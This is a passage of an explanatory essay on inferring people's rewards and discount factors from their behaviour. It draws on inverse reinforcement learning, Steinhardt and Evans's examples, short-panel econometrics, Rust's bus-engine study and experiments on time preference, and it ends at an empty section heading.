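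With plenty of data, Ng and Russell's method also made few mistakes at very low values of γ. Xu and colleagues explain that the method could match the expert's actions one by one, so looking ahead added almost nothing. An algorithm can therefore predict a far-sighted expert's actions well even when it models the expert as hardly looking ahead.

The horizon that best predicts someone's behaviour therefore may not be the one they plan over. We can't correct for the difference by adding a fixed amount to the estimate, because the error varies with the amount of data and the task.

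We cannot tell from this experiment how large the error would be for a person. Xu and colleagues drew their candidates evenly from between 0 and the true γ, so cross-validation could never have returned a value that was too high. An observer of a real person would not know where to put that upper limit. On average, fewer than one of the 20 candidates was above 0.95, so there were almost none with effective horizons between 20 and 100 steps. The softmax algorithm in the previous experiment tended to make agents look too patient, so a fitted γ can also be too high.

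The score in these tests is the number of states in which the copy acts differently from the expert, so it does not measure how close the learned reward is to the true one. A reward learned at a low γ is meant for use with that γ. Combining it with the person's real discount factor might produce a worse plan than using either discount factor with the reward learned at it.

### Alice's deadline

Both experiments assume exponential discounting. Steinhardt and Evans simulated what an observer would infer about someone who may not discount exponentially. In the simulation, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she can work, which has a utility of −1, or relax, which has a utility of 0. If she works, she later receives a reward R, minus a small amount that grows with each day of delay. She can't earn the reward after the ninth day. The observer knows everything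 except R and how Alice makes decisions. Alice relaxes for eight days and does the task on the ninth.

An exponential discounter would not do this, except by accident. She should do the work on the first day or never. If the reward is worth the work, doing it today is better than doing it tomorrow, because tomorrow's net gain is the same or slightly smaller and comes later.

Steinhardt and Evans compared two behavioural models. The first assumes that Alice makes the best choice apart from softmax noise of unknown size. The second also allows for hyperbolic discounting of unknown strength. After Alice had relaxed for six days, the first model gave a very high probability that the task was worth less to her than the effort. The second never gave such a high probability, because a discounter who cares about the task would also have put it off.

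When Alice finally did the work, the first model's estimate of R jumped back to roughly where it had started. The model could fit her whole record only by treating her choices as almost random, and random choices reveal little about what a person wants. An observer who had acted on the sixth day, perhaps by taking the task off Alice's list, would have been confident but quite possibly wrong.

A small calculation shows what the second model can learn from the same record. Suppose the reward R arrives the day after the work, and the small penalty for delay is negligible. Suppose also that Alice is naive in the same sense as in the gym example, meaning she expects to stick to whatever plan looks best today. If she discounts hyperbolically with strength k, working today is worth R/(1 + k) − 1 to her, while a plan to work tomorrow is worth R/(1 + 2k) − 1/(1 + k). She prefers to wait until tomorrow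 if R is below 1 + 2k, and she works on the last day if R is above 1 + k.

| Strength of discounting, k | Values of R that fit Alice's record |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 to 1.2 |
| 1 | 2 to 3 |
| 5 | 6 to 11 |

If we knew k, her procrastination would give us a fairly precise estimate of R. Without knowing k, we learn only that the task is worth more to her than the effort. Adding hyperbolic discounting to the model corrects a serious mistake but brings back the trade-off between reward and discounting.

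The completed record does favour procrastination over noise. If Alice had the same chance of working every day, the probability of eight days off followed by a day of work would be at most 4.3%. A naive discounter with suitable values of k and R would produce that record every time.

Still, there are systematic explanations other than hyperbolic discounting. If the effort varies from day to day, someone with no bias may reasonably wait for an easy day and run out of time. People also misjudge how long things take. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) describes a graduate student who loses sleep to meet a deadline and then misses it. We would normally conclude that the student underestimated the work. But if we model errors only as random noise, we cannot distinguish this student from one who overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later. The paper notes that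 we can correct for such a bias if we already know that people tend to underestimate, and that some IRL algorithms already correct for short-sightedness and hyperbolic discounting.

Steinhardt and Evans also specified Alice's actions directly instead of deriving them from a particular value of R. Their simulation therefore shows how far two observers can disagree about the same record, but not which of them is closer to the truth.

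### Inferring preferences and biases together

The second observer's method comes from Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. They describe a possible agent by what it likes, what it believes about the world, how strongly it discounts, how noisy its choices are, and whether it foresees its own changes of mind. The algorithm goes through a grid of such agents and weighs each one by Bayes' rule:

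P(agent | actions) ∝ P(actions | agent) × P(agent)

The last term is the prior, the probability of each kind of agent before we see what it does. Evans and colleagues spread this probability evenly over a fixed range for each quantity. They write every agent as a short program, so a researcher can add another bias by changing a few lines.

Their examples take place in a small neighbourhood with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain. One person sets out for the café by the shortest route, passes a donut store, and goes in. Someone who wanted donuts from the start would have done better to go to the other branch, which was closer. The algorithm infers that the person either chooses very erratically or is a naive discounter. A naive discounter must prefer the café to the donuts, because they set out for it, but not by enough to resist the donuts when they were close.

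Another person takes a longer route to the café that avoids the donut store, as a sophisticated discounter would if they expected to give in. As with Alice, a range of combinations of the café's value and the strength of discounting fits this choice. For a given strength of discounting, if the café were worth much more to this person, they could have walked past the donuts safely, and if it were worth little, they would have gone straight for a donut. If the noodle shop is closed, another possible explanation is that the person was heading for noodles, found the shop shut, and settled for the café.

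In one example, the same person eats donuts on two occasions out of three and takes the detour to the café once. A model without time inconsistency infers that they prefer donuts and treats the café visit as noise. The model from Evans and colleagues gives a probability of 0.59 that they prefer the café, because the detour makes most sense for someone avoiding temptation. This probability rises if we assume at the outset that very erratic behaviour is less likely, so the conclusion is tentative and depends partly on the researchers' choice of prior.

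Evans and colleagues had no true preferences to check against, so they compared the algorithm with human judges. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% thought the person preferred the café. The reported margin of error is 7 percentage points, so the judges may have been evenly split. In another experiment, 120 people saw evidence that the person liked the café and learned that the person knew the area. They then rated temptation as the best explanation for the stop at the donut store. Without that background, people more often suggested that the person had not known about the closer branch or preferred the second one. The algorithm favoured the same explanations.

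This agreement suggests that the algorithm contains some of the assumptions people use to interpret each other. It doesn't show whether those assumptions are right, and Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority for further work. The judges were also interpreting a familiar situation, a walk to lunch. People have much less practice at judging whether somebody's career choice reflects their values or their impatience.

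## Short records: why long-term goals hardly show

In those simulations, the observer usually saw the agent reach its goal or run out of time. Most records of real people stop much earlier. A website may record only a week of behaviour from someone working towards a goal that is years away.

### The value at the edge of a record

Suppose a record starts tonight and lasts H steps. The discounted total that the person maximises then splits into two parts:

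[r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(H−1) r_(H−1)] + γ^H V(s_H)

Here s_H is the person's state when the record stops, and the continuation value V(s_H) is the value of everything they expect after that. A later reward enters only through the last term, so it can affect a recorded choice only if that choice changes s_H.

Suppose we have a record of Anna's evenings from 14 to 8 days before her exam, and she studies on all seven. When the record stops, with seven days left, each evening of study is worth 25 × 0.95⁷, or about 17.5 units. Discounted to the first evening, a week earlier, that is 12.2 units, still more than the 10 she would get from going out.

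An observer who assumes that Anna gets no reward after the record ends sets V(s_H) to zero, which removes the exam from the model. The observer can then explain her choices only by giving studying itself a reward of at least 10 units an evening. If she chose by softmax, her choice frequencies would imply 12.2 units on the first evening and 16.6 on the last. Potential shaping produced the same love of learning earlier, but this observer's model allows no other explanation.

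The missing term is usually large. For someone with a discount factor of 0.97 per year, 99.94% of the total weight falls after a one-week record ends.

Researchers who work with simulated agents can often ignore this. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) allows an outside process to stop and restart a continuing task at any point, and describes this as common practice in reinforcement-learning experiments. If a simulated agent expects such a cut, its choices will account for it, but a person makes plans that run past the day a company stops recording.

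### What a short panel can still reveal

In economics, a panel is a dataset that follows the same people over time. It is short if it ends before their planning horizon does. Arcidiacono and Miller (2019) note in *Nonstationary dynamic models with finite dependence* that when circumstances change over time, estimation typically requires "assumptions far beyond the length of the data".

Arcidiacono and Miller (2013), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models off Short Panels*, calculate how many quantities a short panel leaves undetermined. They assume that the observer knows the discount factor and the distribution of the random influences on choice, and has set the reward for one action to zero. The number of undetermined quantities is then at most one less than the number of states the person could be in just after the record ends. Anna could have studied on anywhere from none to all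 seven of the recorded evenings, so there are eight possible states and up to seven undetermined quantities.

Researchers can set all the missing continuation values to zero, but Arcidiacono and Miller call this a "crippling limitation". Every inferred reward then depends on an arbitrary choice about the final period, and the meaning of that choice changes with the length of the panel.

They also describe ways to do better. One uses a property called finite dependence, which means later choices can cancel the lasting effects of a current one within a few steps. If Anna studies tonight and goes out tomorrow, she ends up in the same state as if she had gone out tonight and studied tomorrow. Everything after tomorrow is the same in both cases, so it drops out of the comparison. Another is to assume that the reward for each action stays the same over time.

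Together, these two conditions are enough to tell that Anna doesn't enjoy studying, even from a record that ends before the exam. Fourteen days before the exam, studying is worth 2.19 units more to her than going out, and on the next evening it is worth 2.83 more. Her dislike of studying is the same on both evenings, while the pull of the exam grows by a factor of 1/γ. If D is the reward for an evening of study minus the reward for an evening out, then

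(1 − γ)D = 2.19 − 2.83γ

At γ = 0.95, D is about −10, which is correct. The observer also learns that something after the record ends makes an evening of study worth 12.2 units tonight, but not what that thing is or when it will come.

This estimate is sensitive to small errors. An error of 0.1 in the first gap changes D by 2 units, and an observer who assumed a γ of 0.96 would get −13.2. Finite dependence is also much less plausible for larger decisions. Two evenings can be swapped, but someone who has trained as a doctor can't cancel the effects of that choice within a few weeks.

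For some purposes we don't need to know the rewards. In the published version, *Identifying dynamic discrete choice models off short panels* (2020), Arcidiacono and Miller show that a short panel is enough to predict how people will respond to a temporary change in rewards. We could predict how often Anna would go out in a week when someone gave her concert tickets. A short panel is generally not enough to predict how people will respond to a change in what their actions lead to. If a better textbook let Anna learn twice as much in an evening, her response would depend on whether she values the studying or its results.

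### Rewarding the means

The same mistake can occur when people judge behaviour instead of producing it. In a common method of training AI systems, people compare two short stretches of behaviour and say which they prefer. The algorithm treats each choice as a comparison of the total reward within each stretch, but people may also consider where each stretch leads. A chess player shown two sequences of moves will probably prefer the one that leaves the better position, even if neither reaches the end of the game.

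Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) prove in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that if people judge steps by where they lead and the algorithm ignores this, the learned reward for a state equals its value plus a constant. Every useful intermediate state then looks good in itself. The proof applies when each comparison is between two single steps from the same state and the comparisons link all the states.

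An example with three states shows how bad the result can be. An ordinary state has a reward of 0. Each time the agent tries to leave it, it has a 1/15 chance of reaching an intermediate state with a reward of −1. There it can stay or go on to a goal with a reward of 20, after which it returns to the ordinary state. The best policy earns an average of 1.12 units per step. But compared with the ordinary state, the learned reward is 16.8 units higher for the intermediate state and only 18.9 units higher for the goal. An agent that maximises the learned reward therefore stays in the intermediate state forever and earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

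Marklund and colleagues also describe a case from earlier Atari experiments. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) propose adding the continuation value to the model as a separate unknown. They prove that this recovers a reward function that matches the person's preferences, even if the person is wrong about how the environment works. In their experiments, the method also recovered the reward from the choices of simulated people with mistaken beliefs.

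The theorem is harder to apply to a recorded life. It concerns preferences between all possible stretches of behaviour, including ones that start in different places, whereas the record covers only what one person did from where they were. It also assumes that the person expects each stretch to have only a passing effect on the future. That might be true of an evening out, but people choose a degree or a career largely because its effects last.

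### Snapshots of many people

In 2017, Steinhardt and Evans argued that the available data make these problems worse. To learn about a long-term plan, we would like to follow one person while the plan unfolds, but we are much more likely to have short snapshots of many different people, which economists call repeated cross-sections.

If a candidate's support rises by 2 percentage points after a campaign speech, perhaps 2% of voters switched to that candidate, or perhaps 6% switched to the candidate and 4% switched away. Polls that ask different people each time can't distinguish these cases, but a poll that returned to the same people could.

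Long-term plans are also hard to detect in short records. Suppose 100 people are each on a different day of a 100-day plan, which consists of 99 days of dull work and a reward on the last day. On any given day, 99 of them are doing dull work. We would see the same thing if 99 people enjoyed dull work and one did not. Following everyone for 100 days would distinguish the two cases, because each person on the plan would have one day of reward. Steinhardt and Evans suggest that information such as age and occupation would help sort people into groups, but doubt it would be enough.

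Some companies hold long records of individuals, but these mostly cover what people do online. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a student who reads course notes and Wikipedia on most days. The log will probably include the reading, but it is less likely to include the final exam or the internship that follows from a good result. This gap is worse than a random one because it tends to leave out the reward and keep the work, and a longer log of the same kind would mostly add more reading.

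A longer record also covers a person who is still learning. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study someone whose average shortfall from the best policy shrinks to zero over time. They prove that an observer can find out which actions are best for this person, but that no algorithm can guarantee accurate estimates of how much the person values each option. They assume a single episode of finite length without discounting, so their results do not address what lies beyond the record.

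### Ninety-nine dull days

Even a record that includes the payoff may favour the wrong explanation. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which this person enjoys boring tasks predicts the right action 99% of the time. A model that includes the person's plan could be right every time, but a few small errors about how the person carries it out would bring its accuracy below 99%.

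We can measure this by comparing the probability each model assigns to what the person did. Suppose the plan model assigns a probability of 0.98 to each day's action, because it has the right goal but slightly wrong details. The enjoyment model assigns 0.99 to the boring task, which leaves 0.01 for what happens on day 100. The model with the higher sum of log probabilities fits better.

| What we score | Plan model | Enjoyment model | Better fit |
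|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 days | −2.02 | −5.60 | Plan, by 3.6 |
| Days 1 to 99 | −2.00 | −0.99 | Enjoyment, by 1.0 |
| Day 100 alone | −0.02 | −4.61 | Plan, by 4.6 |
| Average over all 94 seven-day windows | −0.141 | −0.119 | Enjoyment, by 0.02 |

The plan model fits the full record clearly better than the enjoyment model. Its lead of 3.6 means the data are about 36 times as probable under the plan model. If the log omits day 100, as it might omit an exam, the enjoyment model fits better.

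The last row shows the result when we take every possible seven-day window of the record and weight them equally. Only one of the 94 windows contains day 100. In each of the other 93, the enjoyment model leads by 0.07, and these leads add up to more than its large loss in the final window.

This result depends on how we cut the record. The windows overlap, so most days count seven times while day 100 counts once. With separate blocks, each day would count once and the plan model would win as before. Longer overlapping windows hardly help, because the enjoyment model wins at every length from 5 to 96 days.

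The calculation also assumes that the plan's end date is built into the plan model. An observer who sees only an isolated week may not know that date. If the plan is equally likely to end on any of the 100 days, the plan model can give the boring task a probability of only about 0.97 on a typical day, and the final action slightly less than 0.01. The enjoyment model then fits better on every day, including the last.

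The choice of model matters when circumstances change. Steinhardt and Evans point out that if a shortcut to the goal appeared, the enjoyment model would predict that the person would ignore it and keep doing the boring task. An assistant that relied on this model might even look for other boring tasks to offer.

### Other evidence of a plan

Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that how someone works may reveal why they do it. A student who reads for pleasure might linger over the interesting chapters, while one preparing for an exam does past papers and skips anything not on the syllabus. Such evidence could be powerful. In the record without day 100, the enjoyment model leads by only 1.0, so one evening with a past paper would put the plan model ahead if that evening were three times as likely under the plan model as under the enjoyment model.

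They reply that researchers have often wrongly expected a model of the underlying mechanism to predict better than a simple one. A detailed model of how people study can be wrong in many more places. Another limit is that past papers show that the student is preparing for an exam, but not whether she wants a career, her parents' approval or a place on another course. Someone's work tends to reveal the next goal in a chain more clearly than the final one.

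In his Alignment Forum introduction to the essay, Rohin Shah notes that the worry about short-term data would disappear if we had a person's entire policy. He is right, because a policy specifies what the person would do in every state, including on day 100 and after a cancelled exam. But nobody can record a person's entire policy. Even if we had one, it would not tell us which reward function is correct, because the log-policy reward would still fit it.

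Prior beliefs about people can also help. Few people enjoy filling in tax forms, and an observer who gives that explanation a low enough prior probability will keep looking for another. Summed over all 94 windows, the enjoyment model's lead is 2.1, so the data are about eight times as probable under that model. Prior odds of 100 to 1 against it would outweigh that. But if we scored 1,000 people the same way, the total lead would be about 2,100, and no reasonable prior could overcome it. An observer who relies on priors therefore also has to correct the scoring or improve the plan model.

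We can also ask people what they are trying to do. A statement such as "my exam is in two weeks" gives the date of the benefit, which is missing from Anna's short record. An observer who knows γ can work out from her choices that an evening of study brings a later benefit worth 12.2 units now, and from the 14-day delay that this benefit will be worth 25 units on exam day. But her statement doesn't include γ, and with γ = 0.97 the same 12.2 units would imply a benefit of about 18.7.

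How much we can trust such statements depends on what they are about. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) notes that text records what people say, not what they do. When people report a past action, the account is usually straightforward. When they say what they will do, they may be expressing an intention, a desire or a goal.

What people say they want can be good evidence of their values even when it predicts their behavior poorly. The naive person who joins a gym and never exercises may sincerely say that they want to be fit, and we could be wrong to conclude from their absence that they don't care about fitness. To use such statements, we need a model of how people's words relate to their goals, just as we need one for their actions, because some people say what they think the listener wants to hear and others have never put their goals into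 words.

### The comparison with language models

Steinhardt and Evans support their caution about detailed models by comparing plans with grammar. Linguists describe sentences as trees, in which words group into phrases and phrases into larger phrases. But the most successful language models of the time essentially predicted each word from the sequence of words before it, and models with built-in trees did worse. Trees helped mainly with distant or nested connections between words, which were too rare to affect the average score much.

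This comparison is out of date. Today's large language models use very long stretches of text, and they predict far better than older models that used only the previous few words. They do this without built-in grammatical trees. By analogy, a sufficiently flexible model trained on long records of behaviour might learn to recognise plans without a hand-written theory of planning. Steinhardt and Evans were right that built-in structure would not give the best predictions, but it no longer follows that the best model will leave out distant connections.

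Average scores remain a problem. Researchers often judge language models by perplexity, which depends on the average log-probability of the tokens (words or parts of words). *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) describes the usual calculation, which slides a window along each document and averages over every token.

*Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) found that this average indicates little about how well a model understands long texts. LLaMA2, which is limited to 4,096 tokens, had about the same perplexity as models built for much longer texts. Among three long-text models, perplexity also did not match performance on most practical tasks, such as answering questions. The paper suggests that perplexity mainly reflects local information, much as our average over seven-day windows mainly reflects the dull days.

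One remedy is to score only the predictions that depend on distant information, much as Steinhardt and Evans proposed concentrating on predictions closely tied to the reward. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) does this with a measure called LongPPL. A reference model predicts each token twice, once from all the preceding text and once from only a nearby chunk. LongPPL keeps the tokens that the full text makes clearly easier to predict, leaving out any that remain hard to predict.

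Applied to the 100-day record, this method would ideally keep only day 100, and the plan model would win by 4.6. But we would first need a reference model that could predict day 100 from the earlier days, which is what we were trying to build. A life may also contain too few such days. The language study skipped texts with fewer than ten key tokens because their scores were often unstable, and most people make decisions like retiring or choosing a first career fewer than ten times.

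### Goals inferred from personal histories

Much recent work on personal data uses long histories to predict something immediate. *From Word Sequences to Behavioral Sequences* (2026) finds that models make smaller errors when they receive more days of a person's language. *Before You Say It* (2026) uses a history of everyday conversations to predict the purpose of someone's next remark. In *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents* (2025), a model might learn from earlier recordings that a person follows a stretching routine after exercise, and it then has to infer what the person wants from the device at that moment. These studies show that long records contain useful information about habits, but they do not test whether a model can infer a goal that takes years to reach.

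*LogToPersona* (2026) infers a description of a person, including personal goals, from only one day of phone activity. To save computation, it removes entries that closely resemble others. If we applied such a filter to our 100-day record, it might leave only one dull day and the final day. The payoff would then be much easier to notice, but we would no longer see that the person worked for 99 days, which is our best evidence of how much the goal matters to them.

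The most direct attempt is *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026). Its system, Tempo, takes screenshots of a person's computer for a week. A language model groups what the screenshots show into actions, the actions into activities, and the activities into "strivings", a psychologist's term for the lasting aims that organise much of what someone does. If a person works out whether they can afford to move to another city and looks up its schools, Tempo might infer that they want to live somewhere cheaper. The person can then edit this, for instance to say that they really want a stable home for their family.

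Tempo does not estimate a reward function or a discount factor. It can suggest goals beyond the end of the record because its language model has learned from text what people usually want when they behave in a certain way. This knowledge acts as a very detailed prior about human plans.

Fourteen people used Tempo for a week and then rated its conclusions from −3 to +3. They gave 80% of the strivings a score of at least 1 for accuracy. Before the week began, they had answered 12 questions about their roles, routines, sources of stress and priorities, though not directly about their goals. These answers hardly affected accuracy, which was 79% without them, but they raised the share of positive ratings for how well a striving matched the person's priorities from 73% to 87%.

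This supports using what people say about themselves, but participants' answers also caused errors. Tempo sometimes gave the answers too much weight and inferred large ambitions from ordinary actions. One participant had to clarify that they weren't changing careers to become a software engineer. Another could tell that a striving was wrong but couldn't correct it because they didn't know their real goal. When people are unsure of their own goals, asking them can't supply the missing continuation value.

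Tempo's record was incomplete in the way Steinhardt and Evans had predicted. Participants said that relationships, health and other parts of their offline lives were central to their goals, but little of this appeared on their screens, and the inferred strivings were skewed towards work. Being watched also changed some people's behaviour. One worked harder than usual, and another blocked WhatsApp for the week. A system that treated this behaviour as typical would overestimate their patience or ambition.

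The ratings are weaker evidence than they appear. Sapkota and colleagues warn that people often accept vague descriptions of their personality as uniquely true of themselves, and several participants approved strivings without checking the behaviour behind them. The study also had no data on later behaviour to compare with the strivings. It would take months or years of follow-up to find out whether someone was really building a business or preparing to move home.

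## Studies of people: what choices over years reveal about discounting

Economists have long used records that span years to study how people save, train and retire. They developed dynamic discrete choice in the 1980s, more than a decade before IRL. As Rawat and Rust explain, the two methods are nearly the same, so it is hard to separate reward from discounting with either.

While IRL researchers have mostly wanted to train machines, economists want to predict how people would respond to untried policies. Denmark, for example, has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, so past records provide little evidence of what a lower tax would do. Rawat and Rust describe a study that inferred Danish car owners' preferences from their choices under the high tax. It predicted that a lower tax on new cars, combined with a higher one on petrol, would benefit most citizens, raise more revenue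 and cut emissions. Since a car lasts for years, such a forecast also depends on how heavily buyers discount the future.

Economists often assume that people have rational expectations, meaning that their beliefs about the consequences of their actions match the true probabilities. When this assumption is wrong, mistaken beliefs can look like impatience. Suppose a saver doesn't discount the future but believes she has a 4% chance of dying each year, when the true figure is 1%. An observer who assumes her beliefs are correct will infer an annual discount factor γ of 0.96/0.99, or about 0.97.

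### Harold Zurcher's buses

The best-known study of this kind, Rust's *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (1987), examined the choices of one person, Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the city buses in Madison, Wisconsin. Every month Zurcher decided whether to replace each bus's engine, which cost about $9,500 for the newer buses, or to keep running the old one and pay for more repairs. Rust had 8,156 monthly observations, including each engine's mileage.

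Rust compared two monthly discount factors chosen in advance, 0 and 0.9999. With γ at 0, Zurcher would consider only the current month's costs. A γ of 0.9999 corresponds to an interest rate of about 0.1% a year. If costs rise linearly with mileage, the far-sighted model fits the whole set of records significantly better. Ferrall (2023), in *Was Harold Zurcher myopic after all?*, corrected some discrepancies in the data processing, repeated the six main tests and got essentially the same p-values.

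The assumed γ had a large effect on the inferred costs. With γ = 0.9999, Rust estimated that a newer bus with 300,000 miles on its engine cost $225 a month more to maintain than one with a fresh engine. Converting his estimates for γ = 0 into dollars in the same way gives about $7,500 a month. Someone who ignores the future would not pay $9,500 to save $225, so a model with γ = 0 can explain the replacements only if old engines cost far more to maintain. Rust considered such costs implausible and took this as evidence that Zurcher looked ahead.

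Rust found it much harder to establish how far ahead Zurcher looked. Changing γ to 0.98 or 0.999999 made almost no difference to the fit, although these monthly factors correspond to yearly interest rates of 27% and practically zero. Zurcher would postpone replacements if new engines cost him more or if he were less patient, and the data could not separate the two explanations. When Rust let the algorithm choose γ, its value drifted towards 1. He suggested that this might be rounding error, or that Zurcher was minimising his long-run average cost without discounting.

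Even the evidence against γ = 0 depended on what Rust assumed about repair costs. The table gives the log-likelihood for all the buses combined. Values closer to zero mean a better fit.

| Assumed relation between costs and mileage | γ = 0.9999 | γ = 0 | Lead of γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | −300.25 | −306.64 | 6.39 |
| Square root | −299.31 | −302.70 | 3.39 |
| Quadratic | −297.94 | −299.33 | 1.39 |
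| Cubic | −296.52 | −296.41 | −0.10 |
| Any function at all | −261.64 | −261.64 | 0 |

As the cost function becomes more flexible, the gap in fit between the two discount factors shrinks, and with no restriction on the function they fit equally well. Choosing between cost functions took information that Zurcher's choices did not contain, so Rust went back and showed him several curves for the monthly chance of replacing an engine at each mileage. Zurcher picked the ones from the straight-line and square-root models, which level off at 7% or 8% after 350,000 miles, whereas the chance rises above 20% in the short-sighted version of the straight-line model.

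### Any discount factor can fit

In 1994 Rust stated the general result that choices alone do not determine the discount factor. Magnac and Thesmar (2002) made this result precise in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*. Even if an economist knows the distribution of the unseen influences on choice and the value of one reference action both now and later, exactly one set of rewards for the other actions fits the data for every discount factor the economist might assume.

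*Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) notes that most economists either fix γ at a plausible value, such as 0.95, or assume a simple formula for the reward. Komarova, Sanches and colleagues (2018) proved that a suitable formula can identify γ, but the estimate then depends on the formula, as the bus engines show. Researchers still often avoid estimating γ. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) allows very flexible rewards but treats γ as known, because inferring it would take more assumptions or other sources of information.

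### How an exclusion restriction works

Economists who estimate discounting often look for something that changes a person's prospects without changing the present reward for an action. If people respond to it today, they must care about the future. This inference relies on the assumption, called the exclusion restriction, that the present reward stays the same.

Suppose people in two towns, Milltown and Newport, can take an unpaid training course this year. Next year, those who took it can choose between a new job and staying at home, while everyone else has to stay at home. The course is equally tiresome in both towns, but the job pays better in Newport. We set the reward for staying at home to 0 and the noise σ to 1.

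Next year, 50% of the trained people take the job in Milltown and 90% in Newport. Under softmax choice, the expected value of having the option is −ln(share who refuse the job), which is 0.69 in Milltown and 2.30 in Newport. This year, the log-odds of taking the course are

ln[p/(1 − p)] = u + γ × (value of having the option)

where p is the share who take the course and u is the unknown reward for taking it. If 30% take it in Milltown and 61% in Newport, the log-odds are −0.85 and 0.45. The difference between them is 1.29 before rounding. Since u is the same in both towns, it cancels when we subtract:

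1.29 = γ × (2.30 − 0.69)

This gives a γ of about 0.80, or a discount rate of 25% a year. The value of u is then about −1.4, so people dislike the course itself. If they had ignored the future, the same share of people would have enrolled in each town.

The result depends on the assumption that the towns differ in nothing else. If Newport's course had a better teacher, or if people in Newport enjoyed studying more, we would wrongly attribute some of the extra enrolment to patience.

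Abbring and Daljord show that more than one value of γ may fit people's choices even with a valid exclusion restriction. When a choice has effects over many periods, the size of the future stakes also depends on γ. People may respond weakly because they care little about a large difference in their prospects, or because they care a lot about a small one. In one example with three states, the same choices fit both γ = 0.34 and γ = 0.95, or effective horizons of 1.5 and 20 steps.

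In some simpler problems, only one discount factor fits. A new engine, for instance, resets the mileage to zero whatever Zurcher did before, so his earlier choices no longer have any effect. For problems with a known end, Abbring and Daljord prove an upper limit on the number of discount factors that can fit. That limit is 39 if the comparison involves the first year of a 40-year career. Fewer may fit in practice, but a single restriction guarantees much less over a working life than over two years.

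Abbring and Daljord describe a study of prescription insurance in the United States. Patients paid 25% of their drug costs until the year's total reached $2,510, and then the full cost until it reached $5,726. A patient whose costs had reached $1,000 and one whose costs had reached $2,400 paid the same for a prescription, but the second was much more likely to face full prices before the year ended. If patients near the limit cut back before reaching it, they were looking ahead. The exclusion restriction requires the medicine to be worth the same to both patients, which is questionable because the patient with $2,400 in costs is probably sicker.

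Another study looked at drivers collecting reward points at petrol stations. They bought petrol more often as they approached a reward, which makes sense if they discounted the reward less when it was closer. The restriction here is that a tank of petrol is equally useful however many points a driver has, which seems easier to accept.

Economists can test exclusion restrictions to some extent, since sometimes no discount factor will reconcile them with the data. But Abbring and Daljord warn that a false restriction may fit perfectly, with the wrong discount factor and rewards. Economists therefore have to defend a restriction on grounds other than its fit.

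*Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) extends the approach to people who give the present extra weight. In its model, a reward one period away has the weight βδ, a reward two periods away has βδ², and so on. A β below 1 produces reversals like those of hyperbolic discounting. Because β and δ are both unknown, economists need at least two exclusion restrictions. Suppose someone has a β of 0.8 and a δ of 0.95, and faces three periods of choices. Their choice in the second period reveals only the product, 0.76, so they look like an exponential discounter with a γ of 0.76. But in the first period they give a third-period reward a weight of 0.72, while the exponential discounter would give it 0.58.

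### Choices between sooner and later money

Experimenters can simplify the problem by offering people known sums of money on known dates. In a 1981 study, the economist Richard Thaler asked people how much they would want later instead of an imagined $15 now. The median answers were $20 in a month, $50 in a year and $100 in ten years. Frederick and colleagues report that these answers imply annual discount rates of 345%, 120% and 19%.

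Later experimenters paid at least some participants according to their choices. In *Estimating Time Preferences from Convex Budgets* (2012), Andreoni and Sprenger had 97 students divide about $20 between earlier and later dates, five to 14 weeks apart. They estimated a discount rate of around 30% a year and found little sign of present bias. They had taken care to make the later payments as convenient and trustworthy as the earlier ones, and gave each student a professor's business card in case a payment failed to arrive.

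Distrust is a particular problem because it can affect choices in exactly the same way as present bias. Suppose someone thinks any payment due after today has a 10% chance of never arriving. They will then multiply the weight of every later reward by 0.9, just as a person with a β of 0.9 would. Researchers with enough exclusion restrictions could measure that β correctly and still not know whether the person is impulsive or distrustful.

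The value of an extra dollar also depends on how much money one has. Suppose someone is indifferent between $100 now and $121 in a year. If each extra dollar is worth the same to them, their discount rate is 21%. But if the value of money rises with its square root, they are comparing 10 units of value with 11, and the rate is 10%. Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2008) measured this effect in *Eliciting Risk and Time Preferences*. They offered 253 Danish adults choices involving around $450, with delays of up to two years and a one-in-ten chance of being paid. They also used choices between gambles to estimate how quickly the value of extra money fell as the sums grew. Accounting for this decline reduced the estimated discount rate from 25% to 10% a year.

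A more basic difficulty is that borrowing and saving let people spend money at a different time from when they receive it. Someone who can borrow and save freely at 5% should accept any later payment that grows by more than 5% a year, however impatient they are, and borrow against it if they want to spend now. Their choices would reveal the bank's interest rate rather than their patience. Someone paying 20% on a credit card has good reason to refuse the same offer. An observer who assumes that people spend each payment on the day it arrives will misread the patience of both.

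Surveys reach far more people but offer weaker incentives. Falk and colleagues surveyed 80,000 people in 76 countries for *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (2018). They measured patience with hypothetical choices between money now and a larger sum in 12 months, and with a question about how willing people were to give something up for a later benefit. They asked respondents to assume no inflation. The resulting index can be used to compare people and countries, but it does not directly give anyone's γ.

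*The Globalizability of Temporal Discounting* (2022), by Ruggeri and colleagues, covered more than 13,000 people in 61 countries. People in countries with higher inflation and worse economic conditions tended to prefer earlier payments. This could reflect a real difference in patience, but we would also expect equally patient people to choose this way if they had learned that money loses value and promises are sometimes broken.

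### Payments spread over decades

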